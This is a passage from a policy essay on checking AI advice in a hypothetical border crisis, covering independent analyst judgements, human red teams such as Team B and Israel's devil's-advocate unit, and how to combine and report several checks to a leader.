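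The evidence from intelligence work is thinner. In the exercise Hughes and colleagues ran with 16 senior British officials, participants examined AI-derived findings much more critically than they usually examine other intelligence. But they knew researchers were watching, and the AI was unfamiliar. They might become less careful with a tool that has been right for months. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more of these mistakes when an automated system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

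A border analyst also has a harder job than a cadet looking at a wing, because she can't check the neighbour's intentions against a picture. She has less evidence to weigh against a confidently worded memo.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

The obvious remedy is to have analysts commit to a judgement first. Experiments on this give mixed results, mainly because they measure different things.

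Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's answers from the start, while others had to record their own diagnosis first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds afterwards. Answering first did not take longer. For life-threatening findings, seeing the AI's answer first had very little effect, which suggests that the radiologists checked those more carefully.

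In a randomised trial with 70 American doctors, answering before seeing the AI's opinion did not improve their scores. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave the doctors difficult cases and a version of GPT-4 designed to compare its diagnosis with theirs. Doctors who consulted the AI from the start scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82% after seeing its opinion. This difference could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI first scored about nine points higher (95% interval 1 to 16).

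Fogliato and colleagues summarise earlier studies, whose results are just as divided. One found that answering first made people slightly more accurate, another found no difference, and a third found that people followed wrong advice less. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a partial explanation, based on its analysis of one experiment. Deciding first can improve how people use advice overall, but does not necessarily help them tell when the AI's judgement is better than their own.

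All these studies measure whether the person's final answer improves, but a leader checking an AI adviser needs the person's first answer, which the AI has not influenced. In the doctors' trial, those first answers scored only 75%, and the AI alone did better than any group of doctors. A hospital that wants the best diagnosis might reasonably let the AI go first. But the leader already has the AI's answer and wants to know whether someone working without it reaches the same conclusion.

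The leader still should not assume the independent human is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

The AI's judgement also needs to be protected from the analyst's. In the doctors' trial, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The system was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. If an analyst types "I think they are preparing to attack, what do you think?", the two opinions are no longer independent.

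### Hiding confidence, requiring reasons and planting errors

Hiding the AI's confidence has less support. The cadets used information about how well tested an adviser was, and *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and ignore it when it was wrong. This presumably depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong, which officials can test on past questions. In the border case, hiding the 85% would still leave the word "exercise" in the memo, so the analyst would know which answer the AI favoured. It is better to hide the whole answer until she has given hers, then show her everything.

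The evidence on written reasons is indirect. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) found that breaking a decision into visible steps could help on difficult tasks when the AI's advice was misleading, if people considered each step. In *Engaging with AI*, reflective questions made people think more critically about the AI's suggestions, but people still tended to follow the wrong ones.

Requiring people to give reasons can also backfire if they must do so only when they disagree. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures and made some wrong. Participants who had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one caught fewer errors than those who only had to click "incorrect".

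The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment as evidence that extra effort discourages people from correcting AI. That is accurate, but it omits that the same participants also rejected fewer correct figures and that their overall accuracy did not fall. For a leader who fears a missed attack more than a needless check, missing an error is still worse than rejecting a correct figure. An analyst should therefore have to write as much to agree with the AI as to disagree.

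Beck and colleagues also found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and that a bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference. The bonus was only 75 pence for the top tenth, so the bonus result is weak evidence about analysts whose careers depend on being right.

Of the remedies, planting known errors has the least evidence of making people more careful. Half the participants saw three wrong figures at the start and half saw three correct ones, but both groups did equally well afterwards. Telling people which errors they missed might work better.

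Planted errors are more useful for finding out what reviewers miss. Participants caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong place in the table, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted. A government that plants only misspelt place names in AI memos could conclude that its analysts are vigilant, although they would miss a faulty inference about the neighbour's motives. It should also plant faulty inferences, using old files so that no false claim reaches a leader during a crisis.

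### Dependence that nobody reports

Analysts' judgement can depend on the AI even if they haven't seen its answer. If the same model summarised the intercepts for them, they work from what the summary includes. Hughes and colleagues warn that using AI to summarise or select intelligence can mean searching the same material repeatedly while ignoring the rest.

In *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment with customer reviews, an AI summary influenced people's opinions more when they read it before the original reviews than after. The reviews had the same influence in either order. An analyst who has to use a summary should therefore read at least some of the original intercepts first.

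Drafting with the model is harder to notice. An analyst may ask it only to tidy her prose, and accept an edit that changes "may be an exercise" to "is probably an exercise". She may also have discussed the neighbour with it for weeks before the crisis. If her office gives everyone an AI assistant, as the CIA plans to, she may not think of using the assistant as consulting the AI adviser, even when the two run on the same model.

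Agreement among analysts who all saw the same AI suggestion can overstate the quality of their judgement. Beck and colleagues make this point about studies of AI-assisted labelling, which often judge quality by how far the reviewers agree. They also cite research on text labelling in which people working alone made fairly random mistakes, while people correcting a machine's labels made more systematic ones, which a vote among reviewers can't remove.

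*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* cites an experiment in which AI advice made people's answers more similar, and the group lost knowledge that only some of its members had. One analyst may remember that the neighbour's general once ignored an order. If she dismisses this as irrelevant because of the memo, the leader will never hear about it.

A rule against using AI won't be enough. In the doctors' trial, six of the 70 participants did not follow the instructions for using the AI in every case, even though a researcher was available to help throughout. An analyst with a deadline and no supervisor has more reason to take a shortcut. Officials are more likely to find out if they ask each analyst which tools they used and for what, and don't punish honest answers.

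The British officials and analysts whom Hughes and colleagues consulted generally thought that a final intelligence report need only mention that AI was used. A cross-check requires more detail about how it was used, because having a model translate one intercept threatens independence much less than having it write the first draft.

### A protocol for the border case

The steps below build on the standard experimental procedure, in which a person answers, sees the advice and answers again.

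1. Choose three analysts who know the neighbour and have not seen the AI's memo or attended a meeting about it. Include at least one who is sceptical of AI.
2. Give them the original images and intercepts. If there are too many to read, have a person choose the selection, and add some documents at random from the rest.
3. Have them work separately, without AI tools. If they need one for translation, use a different developer's model and record what it did.
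4. Ask the question that the AI answered, in the same words. Each analyst writes down a probability, the evidence behind it and what would change their mind.
5. Save these answers where nobody can edit them, and keep them out of the AI's prompts.
6. Before showing the memo, ask each analyst to guess the AI's figure and explain the guess. An analyst who says "I heard it was 15%" was not working independently.
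7. Show them the memo. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants had to pick out the features that each AI had emphasised, which proved that they had read its advice. Analysts can likewise state the AI's main reason before they answer again.
8. Ask for a second probability, with written reasons whether or not it has changed.
9. Report both sets of answers to the leader.

Suppose the AI puts the chance of an attack at 15%, and the analysts answer as follows.

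| | Before the memo | After the memo | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 30% | 22% | "The AI has seen more exercises than I have." |
| Analyst 2 | 24% | 19% | The memo cites a rail timetable that she had missed. |
| Analyst 3 | 18% | 16% | None given. |
| Average | 24% | 19% | |

A leader whose threshold is 20% would mobilise on the first average and stand down on the second. The second average is not necessarily worse, because the rail timetable may be real evidence. Someone should check it and show it to the other two analysts. Analyst 1 learned nothing new about the border and only deferred to the AI, so the leader should use her estimate of 30%. Analyst 3 should explain the change or go back to 18%.

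If a crisis allows only an hour, officials can drop the second round and keep the first. The pathologists relied more on the AI when they were short of time, so answering before seeing the memo is even more important for a rushed analyst.

### Testing whether independence held

A record of many questions can show whether the analysts were independent, which a single crisis cannot. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that the informative questions are those on which the analyst and the AI first disagreed. If they agreed from the start, nobody can tell whether the AI influenced the final answer.

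Suppose an analyst and an AI each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, are each right on 80, and make independent errors. They disagree on 32. After seeing the AI's answers, the analyst responds like this:

| First answers | Analyst switches | Analyst keeps her answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, analyst wrong (16 questions) | 12 | 4 |
| AI wrong, analyst right (16 questions) | 10 | 6 |

She switches almost as readily when the AI is wrong as when it is right, so she is mostly deferring to it. Her score still rises from 80 to 82, but her agreement with the AI is now much weaker evidence that an answer is right. Before she saw its answers, they were right 94% of the time when they agreed, like the independent advisers in the earlier example. Afterwards, they agree on 90 questions and are right on 76 of them, or 84%.

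Officials can measure the AI's influence more directly with an experiment on old cases. They give a randomly chosen half of the analysts a memo that puts the chance of attack at 15%, and the other half the same memo with the figure changed to 45%. If the two groups then give average estimates of 22% and 34%, the 30-point difference between the memos has moved the estimates by 12 points, a weight of 0.4. Random assignment avoids the problem in the pathology study. With 20 analysts in each group, and estimates that typically vary by about 15 points, the 95% interval for the weight would run from about 0.1 to 0.7. Because that range is so wide, officials should use several cases. They should also tell the analysts afterwards what they changed.

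Neither test detects an analyst who secretly consulted the model before giving her first answer. To check for this, officials can compare the analysts' mistakes with those of two equally accurate models, one the office uses and one nobody there can access. Suppose each model is wrong on 20 past questions that the other gets right. If the analysts' first answers repeat ten of the office model's mistakes but only three of the other's, a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The analysts may have used the office model directly or read summaries it wrote. Either way, the leader should seek the next independent judgement from analysts in a department that does not use that model.

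## Using a human red team

Officials ask a second analyst for her own view of whether an attack is coming, whereas they ask a red team to find out how the AI's advice could fail, or to reason as the neighbour's government would. The term "red team" comes from the Cold War, when red stood for the Soviet side, according to *פרקליט השטן* ("The Devil's Advocate", 2023), a book on Israeli intelligence. A devil's advocate does similar work by arguing against whatever view prevails.

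A red team told to argue that an attack is coming will do so whether or not it is true, so the leader should not count its conclusion as a vote or average it with the analysts' estimates. Its useful findings are the specific ones that others can check, such as an assumption nobody had examined.

### Attacking an AI recommendation

In the border case, the red team gets the adviser's memo, the file it was based on and access to the same model. It first lists what must be true for the advice to be sound, including anything the memo takes for granted. It then reverses each assumption and works out what the evidence would look like.

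Egypt and Syria's attack on Israel on 6 October 1973 shows why a red team is useful. In that day's intelligence bulletin, the CIA judged that an attack made little sense for Egypt and would be "suicidal" for Syria's president (extract reproduced in Marchio, 2023, *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*). The judgement seems to assume that a government starts a war only if it expects to win. A red team could have asked what Egypt might gain from a war it did not win. President Sadat wanted to cross the Suez Canal, hold some ground and force a negotiation, which was much easier than defeating Israel.

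For the border memo, the list might include these three assumptions:

| Assumption | Reversed | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour would lose a war, so it won't start one. | It wants one district that it can seize and keep. | Units trained for that terrain, or new claims to the district |
| An attack would need weeks of visible preparation. | The army left its supplies behind after last spring's exercise. | Images of the depots from last summer |
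| Officers who call it an exercise know the plan. | They believe what they say, because nobody has told them. | Orders at a higher level |

Even a genuine report from a sincere source can mislead. Three days before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, the CIA circulated a Syrian officer's explanation that his army was massing because it feared an Israeli attack.

Next, the team looks for missing evidence. If the troops are on exercise, somebody has probably appointed umpires and booked trains to take the troops home. An AI adviser may not notice that the file mentions neither. The team can ask the defence attaché in the neighbour's capital to find out whether these arrangements have been made.

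The team also rewrites the prompt, as in the earlier swap test. It could tell the model that the staff favour mobilising and ask for a critique, then do the same for standing down, to see whether the model argues against whichever option the staff are said to favour. The team should write ten versions before running any of them, because someone who keeps rewriting a prompt can probably get any model to change its advice eventually.

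Finally, the team writes the neighbour's best reply to each option. If the leader stands down, a neighbour planning an attack might extend the exercise by a week and invite foreign observers to the quiet end of the border. Officials can give this reply to the AI adviser and ask whether it would still advise waiting. If so, they should ask which event would change its advice, and whether that event would come early enough to leave time to mobilise.

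### Team B

The best-known American red team grew out of a 1975 request from an outside board that advised the president on intelligence. The board thought official estimates understated the build-up of Soviet nuclear forces, and it wanted a competing analysis. The CIA's director, William Colby, put off the request, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it in 1976.

Three outside "B Teams" then examined the data that government analysts had used. Two were technical teams, which Marchio says studied air defence and missile accuracy. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), these two teams had a useful exchange with the analysts.

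The third team, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists Paul Wolfowitz and General Daniel Graham among those present. The team concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority over the United States and building forces to fight and win a nuclear war. It argued that the official estimates were wrong because analysts had interpreted Soviet weapons through American ideas about deterrence.

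The Senate committee considered outside review legitimate and did not judge whose estimate was right, but it found that the choice of members had predetermined the third team's conclusion. The team also spent much of its effort on old estimates instead of producing an alternative to the current one. The intelligence agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior specialists to argue with prominent outsiders. Somebody then leaked details to the press.

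Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a committee member, defended the selection. He argued that the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to choose people who disagreed with them. Senator Gary Hart replied, in effect, that the board had wanted a different conclusion rather than a better estimate. Moynihan's argument is reasonable if the team's job is to find weaknesses. But a team chosen for its views cannot provide independent evidence that those views are right, and people treated its report as such evidence in public debate.

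Later judgements are mostly harsh. The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes the scholar Raymond Garthoff, who wrote after the records became available that "virtually all" of the team's criticisms had proved wrong. Marchio says the episode is remembered as a classic case of politicised intelligence. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) defends part of the critique, arguing that analysts still make some of the mistakes the team described, such as looking at each weapons programme in isolation. Both views could be correct, since a team can find a real flaw in someone's reasoning and still reach a worse conclusion.

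In 2005, a US commission on intelligence failures wanted contrarian groups "licensed to be troublesome", but warned that they should not only argue for a harder line, as Team B had. In the border case, a red team that attacks the advice to stand down will naturally argue for mobilisation, so somebody should attack that argument just as hard.

### Israel's devil's-advocate unit

After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a department to correct the opposite mistake, a reassuring consensus, by checking and contradicting the assessments of its other branches. Al Majalla dates the department to 1974 and translates its Aramaic nickname, *Ifcha Mistabra*, as "the opposite turned out to be true".

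Kuperwasser (2007), who had run the research division whose work the unit criticised, describes the unit in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*. Experienced officers whom the analysts respected wrote papers against the official assessments, which went directly to the intelligence chief and all major decision-makers. The unit also examined possible disasters that the defence establishment thought unlikely. Separately, any analyst could write a "different opinion" memo without criticism from senior officers, though few did.

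The unit correctly argued that the Lebanese group Hezbollah had Iranian anti-ship missiles, which naval intelligence denied. In 2006, a missile hit an Israeli ship whose defences were switched off, killing four people, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security*.

The same thing happened on a much larger scale in 2023. The unit's head says he sent written warnings to military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September and repeated them at two meetings, as The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports. According to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*, he wrote that Hamas, the group ruling Gaza, had changed its outlook and would soon attack. Senior officials ignored the warnings. Hamas attacked on 7 October, killing about 1,200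 people and abducting about 250.

By then the unit had only a handful of staff. Bar (2024), in *7 October*, adds that the army had lowered the rank of the unit's commander and that the unit had lost its relevance. *Intelligence Supervision*, the Israeli research institute INSS's review of the 2023 book, reports the book's finding that the unit was most effective when the intelligence chief trusted its head.

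The unit therefore did what its founders wanted but failed because nobody had to act on its warnings. A leader can reduce this risk by requiring a named official to answer each red-team warning in writing before the decision. The answer should state what evidence would prove the official wrong.

The Israeli army says it now gives minority assessments more prominence, according to Ynetnews' *Three years after Oct. 7, IDF changes as Hamas, Hezbollah endure*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *بعد 3 سنوات على «7 أكتوبر»... ماذا غيّرت إسرائيل في أجهزتها الاستخبارية؟* (2026) reports that the army also wants planners to consider what an enemy could do, not only what it seems to intend. The second change may matter more because it still protects the country when everyone misreads the enemy's intentions. Neither change has yet faced a test comparable to October 7.

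### Assigned and sincere dissent

American officials also considered a permanent devil's advocate after the 1973 war. When the intelligence staff interviewed senior managers in 1974, some objected that the role was artificial. They expected the advocate to take increasingly extreme positions, partly because everyone would know the dissent was an act. Marchio found no record that Colby made a decision on the proposal.

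Experiments give this objection some support. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared people's reactions to a sincere dissenter and to someone playing devil's advocate. People produced more and better solutions in response to sincere dissent than to any of the three versions of devil's advocate the researchers tested. A year later, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied groups of three employees or managers. Groups whose members really disagreed searched for information less one-sidedly, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than giving a group a devil's advocate did.

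These short exercises suggest looking first for someone who already doubts the advice. If one of the analysts in the border case actually expects an attack, she should lead the red team. Officials should assign the role only if nobody disagrees. The exercises were not intelligence crises, however, and they do not show that assigned dissent is useless.

However, the Institute for Defense Analyses reports that in 2023, junior Israeli analysts and border sentries who were sincerely worried repeatedly raised the alarm, and their superiors ignored them as well. Unlike the dissenters in the experiments, sentries are not usually in the room with the people deciding.

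The Cipher Brief concludes that agencies should train all analysts in structured techniques instead of relying on lone contrarians. The best known of these techniques is **analysis of competing hypotheses**, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer devised. An analyst lists every explanation and every piece of evidence in a table, marks which explanations each piece contradicts, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. In the border case, the explanations might be an exercise, an attack and intimidation.

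The method has done poorly in tests. In 2019, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel reported on a study of 50 intelligence analysts, some of whom used it on a problem with a known probabilistic answer. They found mixed evidence on whether it reduced confirmation bias, and it may have made the analysts' judgements less consistent. In a related 2018 paper, analysts who used the method were slightly less accurate than those who didn't. Making each analyst's probabilities add up to 100% and then averaging across analysts cut the error by about 61%. The table may still help a red team notice a forgotten explanation, but a leader shouldn't trust a probability more because the team used the table to produce it.

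### Ritual dissent and false alarms

A red team can also become a formality. Marchio writes that the managers in the 1974 study most readily accepted the kinds of challenge least likely to affect their work. An AI adviser makes this easier, because an official can ask it to add a paragraph of counterarguments to every memo, and readers will soon skip the paragraph.

False alarms can also make the people who dismissed them more credible. In the spring of 1973, Israel prepared for an Egyptian attack that did not come. Its intelligence chief, Eli Zeira, had thought war unlikely, and being right made his reassurances more convincing in October, just before Egypt attacked.

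But even a useful red team will often be wrong. Suppose that 15 of every 100 build-ups end in an attack and the rest are exercises, and that the team warns before 80% of the attacks and during 40% of the exercises. It gives 12 correct warnings and 34 false ones. After a warning, the chance of attack is 12/46, or 26%; without a warning, it is about 6%. A leader whose threshold for mobilising is 20% should act on the warnings, although nearly three in four are false. If the team warned every time, the leader would learn nothing from its warnings, because the chance of attack after each one would still be 15%.

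Officials should record both the red team's warnings and the times it examined the advice and found no serious fault. The team must be free to report that it found none. Otherwise the leader cannot tell a real warning from one the team raised only because its job is to find faults.

General Samuel Wilson's 1975 proposal to Colby offers a way to limit the number of challenges. Under it, Colby's deputy in charge of the officers who produced the major estimates would normally have appointed a devil's advocate only for papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or very damaging if wrong. The border memo qualifies, but most papers would not. For AI advice, controversy could be a misleading criterion, because a panel of models that share an error may all agree.

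### What people add and what they share

People can know things that no model has been given. An officer who runs a secret source can judge whether that source has lied before. A diplomat who has negotiated with a neighbouring country's president may know that the president always makes a last offer before acting. Such knowledge is often unwritten, so the red team should include someone who has dealt with the adversary in person.

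Knowledge of the language also matters. Ynet's *בין שני מחדלים* quotes Roni Numa, a retired Israeli general who examined the army's handling of an intercepted Hamas attack plan. He was astonished that serious people had thought speech-to-text software could replace Arabic-speaking radio listeners. A transcript can lose a speaker's hesitation or sarcasm, and a second model reading the same transcript cannot recover it.

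People are also personally accountable. A general who signs an assessment can face questions from parliament and lose his job. This may make his analysis more careful, or only his wording more cautious. Senator Malcolm Wallop, in his separate views in the Senate committee's report, complained that experts often hedge so that, whatever happens, they can point to a paragraph that fits it.

None of this makes people independent of each other. A former officer writes in JNS's *I was caught by surprise on Oct. 7* that all three Israeli intelligence services misunderstood Hamas's strategy in 2023. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph says in Ynetnews' *50 years and one day* that many people in military intelligence warned of war in 1973, but most of the directorate was wrong in 2023. Israel had obtained Hamas's plan more than a year before the attack, but having secret sources did not solve the problem.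 An expert committee later found that other important information available on the night of the attack could have led to a warning if analysts had interpreted it differently.

A human red team may even share the models' assumptions. If officials have said for years that the neighbour is deterred, newspapers have repeated it and models have learned it from them, so a red team drawn from those officials would add little. Richard Shryock, who led American reviews of intelligence failures in the 1970s, wanted challengers who did not share the analysts' preconceptions and did not read every new report. But outsiders miss details, and the Israeli unit's critics sometimes lost credibility with analysts for that reason. A mixed team seems best, with one member who knows the neighbour thoroughly and another who has never worked on it.

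### Red teams that use AI

A small red team cannot read everything an AI adviser has read. The INSS review describes a growing gap in resources and technical skill between the Israeli unit and the analysts it monitors, and increasing trust in automation. Claver, who holds the post he describes in *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch Military Intelligence*, also thinks the role's long-term value depends on acquiring the technical literacy to review data-driven systems.

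The red team could use AI to keep up. In a 2024 experiment by Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues, groups made decisions with an AI recommendation while a language model played devil's advocate. The experiment found some evidence that groups relied on the recommendation more appropriately when the model argued against it. The decisions were not strategic, so the result is only a reason to try the method.

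In the border case, the team should write its own list of assumptions before asking a model from another developer to add to it, because a list from the model can anchor the team as easily as a forecast from the model can. The model can also search thousands of old reports for exercises that turned into attacks, provided that a person reads the original reports. If every item on the final list came from the model, the team has only given the leader another AI opinion.

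## Combining the checks and reporting to the decision-maker

By now the leader in the border case may have a panel's forecasts, a debate, three analysts' estimates and a red team's list of assumptions. Multiplying the shares of errors that each check misses gives the share that gets past all of them only if the checks fail independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states the rule for layers of computer security, where the probability that an attack succeeds equals the product of the layers' miss rates if the layers fail independently. If several layers share a weakness, the probability is higher.

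### Why the success rates cannot be multiplied

Suppose an AI adviser's recommendation is wrong 20% of the time. The panel catches 50% of the errors, debate catches 40% and the analysts catch 60%. If the checks were independent, 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 2.4%, of all recommendations would be errors that all three checks missed.

Now suppose that half of the errors come from something that also misleads the checkers, such as a false briefing.

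| Kind of error | Panel catches | Debate catches | Analysts catch | Recommendations with an uncaught error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared (10% of recommendations) | 0% | 20% | 30% | 0.1 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 5.6% |
| Other (10% of recommendations) | 100% | 60% | 90% | 0.1 × 0 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0% |
| All errors | 50% | 40% | 60% | 5.6% |

A government that tested each check separately would get the same three averages in both cases, even though more than twice as many errors get through in the second.

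*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) multiplies miss rates in this way for a person who notices 80% of hazards and an AI system that notices 60%, leaving 8% unnoticed. The paper says the benefit depends on the two making largely unrelated mistakes. If the AI system missed 80% of the hazards that the person missed, instead of 40%, they would together miss 16% of all hazards. Software tests suggest that such overlap is common. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of programs written by twelve models, in which a majority vote of five achieved less than half of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed.

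Officials can remedy this by running all three checks on the same 50 known errors, some from old files and some planted, and counting how many get past every check. Six should get through if the checks fail independently, and 14 if they share errors as in the example. Fifty errors are enough to distinguish these two cases but not to measure the miss rate precisely. If 14 get through, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 17% to 42%. The test covers only facts and forecasts, not recommendations.

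### An hour, a day or a week

The same example shows what a government loses by leaving out a check.

| Checks used | Uncaught errors if independent | Uncaught errors if half are shared |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| Debate and analysts | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Panel and analysts | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Panel and debate | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Analysts alone | 8.0% | 8.0% |

When the models share errors, the panel and debate together do no better than the analysts alone. The analysts' separate judgement should therefore be the last check to be dropped.

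Debate should usually be the first check to drop. Dropping the panel instead would let through slightly fewer errors in this example, but it would save only a few minutes, since the models can answer while the analysts read. A debate takes up a judge's time, and someone has to check the quotations. Officials can keep part of debate's benefit by asking another developer's model for one written critique, which accounted for most of that benefit in Elasky and colleagues' experiments.

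| Time available | Order of work | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | Analysts read the original evidence while the panel answers. Another model writes one critique. An official traces the most important claim to its source. | Full debate, red team, the analysts' second answers |
| One day | After the same first steps, two models debate and then swap sides. The analysts read the memo and answer again. A small red team lists the assumptions. The panel answers again without the most important source. | Replays of past cases, a rival country's model |
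| One week | After all of this, the intelligence service traces disputed sources and a third model attacks the premises that both debaters share. The red team writes the neighbour's best replies. Everyone forecasts again once new evidence arrives. | Nothing, but set a date for the final answers |

In every version, the analysts start first, before anyone can show them the memo. In the one-hour version, an official should spend the first five minutes writing a question with a number and a date, and marking the claims that could change the decision. The last ten minutes are for writing the report. Choosing the models, measuring their shared errors and testing them for a tendency to escalate all have to happen before the crisis.

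### When to stop and when to return the question

Officials can stop checking once no plausible result of another check would change the decision. They have to stop when only enough time is left to mobilise. Officials should write down the checks at the start, or they may stop as soon as they get the answer they want.

Some problems call for a different question rather than another check. The question should go back to the official who wrote it if the advisers have interpreted it differently, or if the right answer may not be among the options. In the border case, "exercise or attack?" should go back because it leaves out intimidation. A question also needs rewriting if its answer depends on a premise that turns out to be false. If the advisers agree about the facts and the forecast but disagree about how much risk to accept, the leader should decide.

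### When the checks conflict

Counting each check as one vote would ignore how much their errors overlap. Suppose the panel and the analysts each object to 10% of sound recommendations, the debate objects to 15%, and these false alarms are independent. If half of the adviser's errors are shared, as before, the chance that a recommendation is wrong depends on which checks object.

| Who objects | Chance that the recommendation is wrong |
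|---|---|
| Nobody | 9% |
| Panel only | 6% |
| Debate only | 13% |
| Analysts only | 28% |
| All three | 98% |

In this example, the panel never catches shared errors, and the other checks usually catch the errors that aren't shared. An objection from the panel alone is therefore usually a false alarm. An objection from the analysts alone deserves more attention because they can catch errors that the panel can't. A real panel would sometimes catch a shared error, so a government should build this table from its own tests.

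Even when the analysts object, the recommendation is still sound 72% of the time, so their objection alone should not block it. As with a split panel, somebody should check the disputed claim, and the leader should act on the combined forecast if the deadline comes before the check is finished. Easily reversed steps, such as recalling officers from leave, are a good choice if the forecasts fall on both sides of the leader's threshold.

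### Combining the models' forecast with the analysts'

Suppose the analysts put the chance of attack at 24% and the panel puts it at 15%. Combining the two estimates may improve accuracy even if one source is less accurate than the other. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, studied when language models improve existing forecasts from markets, crowds or statistical methods. They used 4,974 resolved yes-or-no questions and four open models, which did not see the existing forecasts. The best model's Brier score was about 25% worse than the existing forecasts' score after those forecasts were corrected for their usual bias. Combining the models with the corrected forecasts still improved the forecasts' score by 3.35% (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%).

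Let *g* be the existing forecast, *f* the model's forecast and *y* the outcome. The combined forecast is *g* + *w*(*f* − *g*), where *w* is the weight on the model. The weight that would have minimised the squared error on past questions is:

*w* = − average of (*f* − *g*)(*g* − *y*) / average of (*f* − *g*)²

The weight is positive if the model tends to be higher than the existing forecast when that forecast is too low, and lower when it is too high. A model that often differs from the existing forecast still gets a weight of zero if the differences are unrelated to that forecast's errors.

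The models received an average total weight of about 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants, and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. Three border analysts are a very small crowd, so 0.20 is the better guide. It gives a combined forecast of 24 + 0.2 × (15 − 24), or about 22%, while a simple average would give 19.5%. For a leader whose threshold for mobilising is 20%, the choice of weights would determine whether they mobilise, so officials should fix the weights before they see the forecasts.

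The weights may not work as well for questions about secret troop movements. Only 72 of the questions came from a database of armed conflicts, too few for a precise estimate. The models also made their forecasts after the events, although the researchers used only questions dated at least a month after each model's training data ended. On a later set of 1,173 questions, the improvement was about as large, but its uncertainty interval included zero.

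With fewer than 150 resolved questions, the method also returns the existing forecast without using the models, which is a sensible rule for governments with short records. In the border case, such a government would use the analysts' 24% and report the panel's figure separately. Showing the models the existing forecast beforehand cut the value of combining them by about half, which is another reason to keep the analysts' estimates out of the prompts.

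### What the leader needs to know

Hughes and colleagues recommend reporting in layers, with an assessment that anyone can understand and technical details for those who ask. In their exercise, the officials who knew most about AI led the conversation and partly excluded the others. One participant did not feel confident enough to make a decision.

They also propose that analysts combine a model's accuracy and past consistency into a single confidence rating. A single rating is easy to read, but it would hide the problem cross-checking is meant to find, because a panel that keeps repeating the same mistake would score well on consistency. The first page should therefore give the effective number of votes in plain words, such as "three models that count as about one and a half".

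Later guidance from PHIA, the office that sets standards for British intelligence assessment, separates probability from confidence. Under *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), analysts use a fixed term for each range of probabilities, separately rate how sound the basis for the judgement is (high, moderate or low), and explain what doubt remains. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the American equivalent, forbids putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. But a paper from the US National Intelligence University argues that confidence levels still confuse readers, partly because agencies define them differently. A leader learns more from a specific reason for doubt, such as "we could not trace the intercepted message", than from the label "moderate confidence".

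PHIA prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements are not based on quantitative data, and a number can look too precise. Words are too vague for this decision. In the British system, "highly unlikely" means roughly 10% to 20%. A leader with a threshold of 5% should mobilise anywhere in that range, but the phrase sounds like a reason to stand down. The American "very unlikely" covers 5% to 20%. The report should give the number and its range, with the official term beside them.

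A report on cross-checked advice should also cover:

- **The claims checked**, who checked them and against what source. Under the American standards, analysts must also name the assumptions that hold up an argument and explain what follows if those are wrong.
- **The dissent and its reasons.** Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an article in the CIA's journal, counts bringing out dissent among an analyst's central tasks. The dissenter should write this part or approve it, because a model's summary might soften it.
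- **What no check could test**, such as whether the neighbour's government has made a decision.
- **What AI contributed.** A US standard of December 2024 tells analysts how to cite generative AI and other AI services, according to Federal News Network.

### Objections to the whole procedure

**Checking may give false assurance.** The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) warns that decision-makers who misjudge what AI can do may rely on it too much. A list of passed checks could make this worse. In the example above, a recommendation that passes all three checks is still wrong 9% of the time, but someone who assumed the checks were independent would calculate 4%. A leader willing to accept a 5% chance of error would reject the advice at 9% but follow it at 4%.

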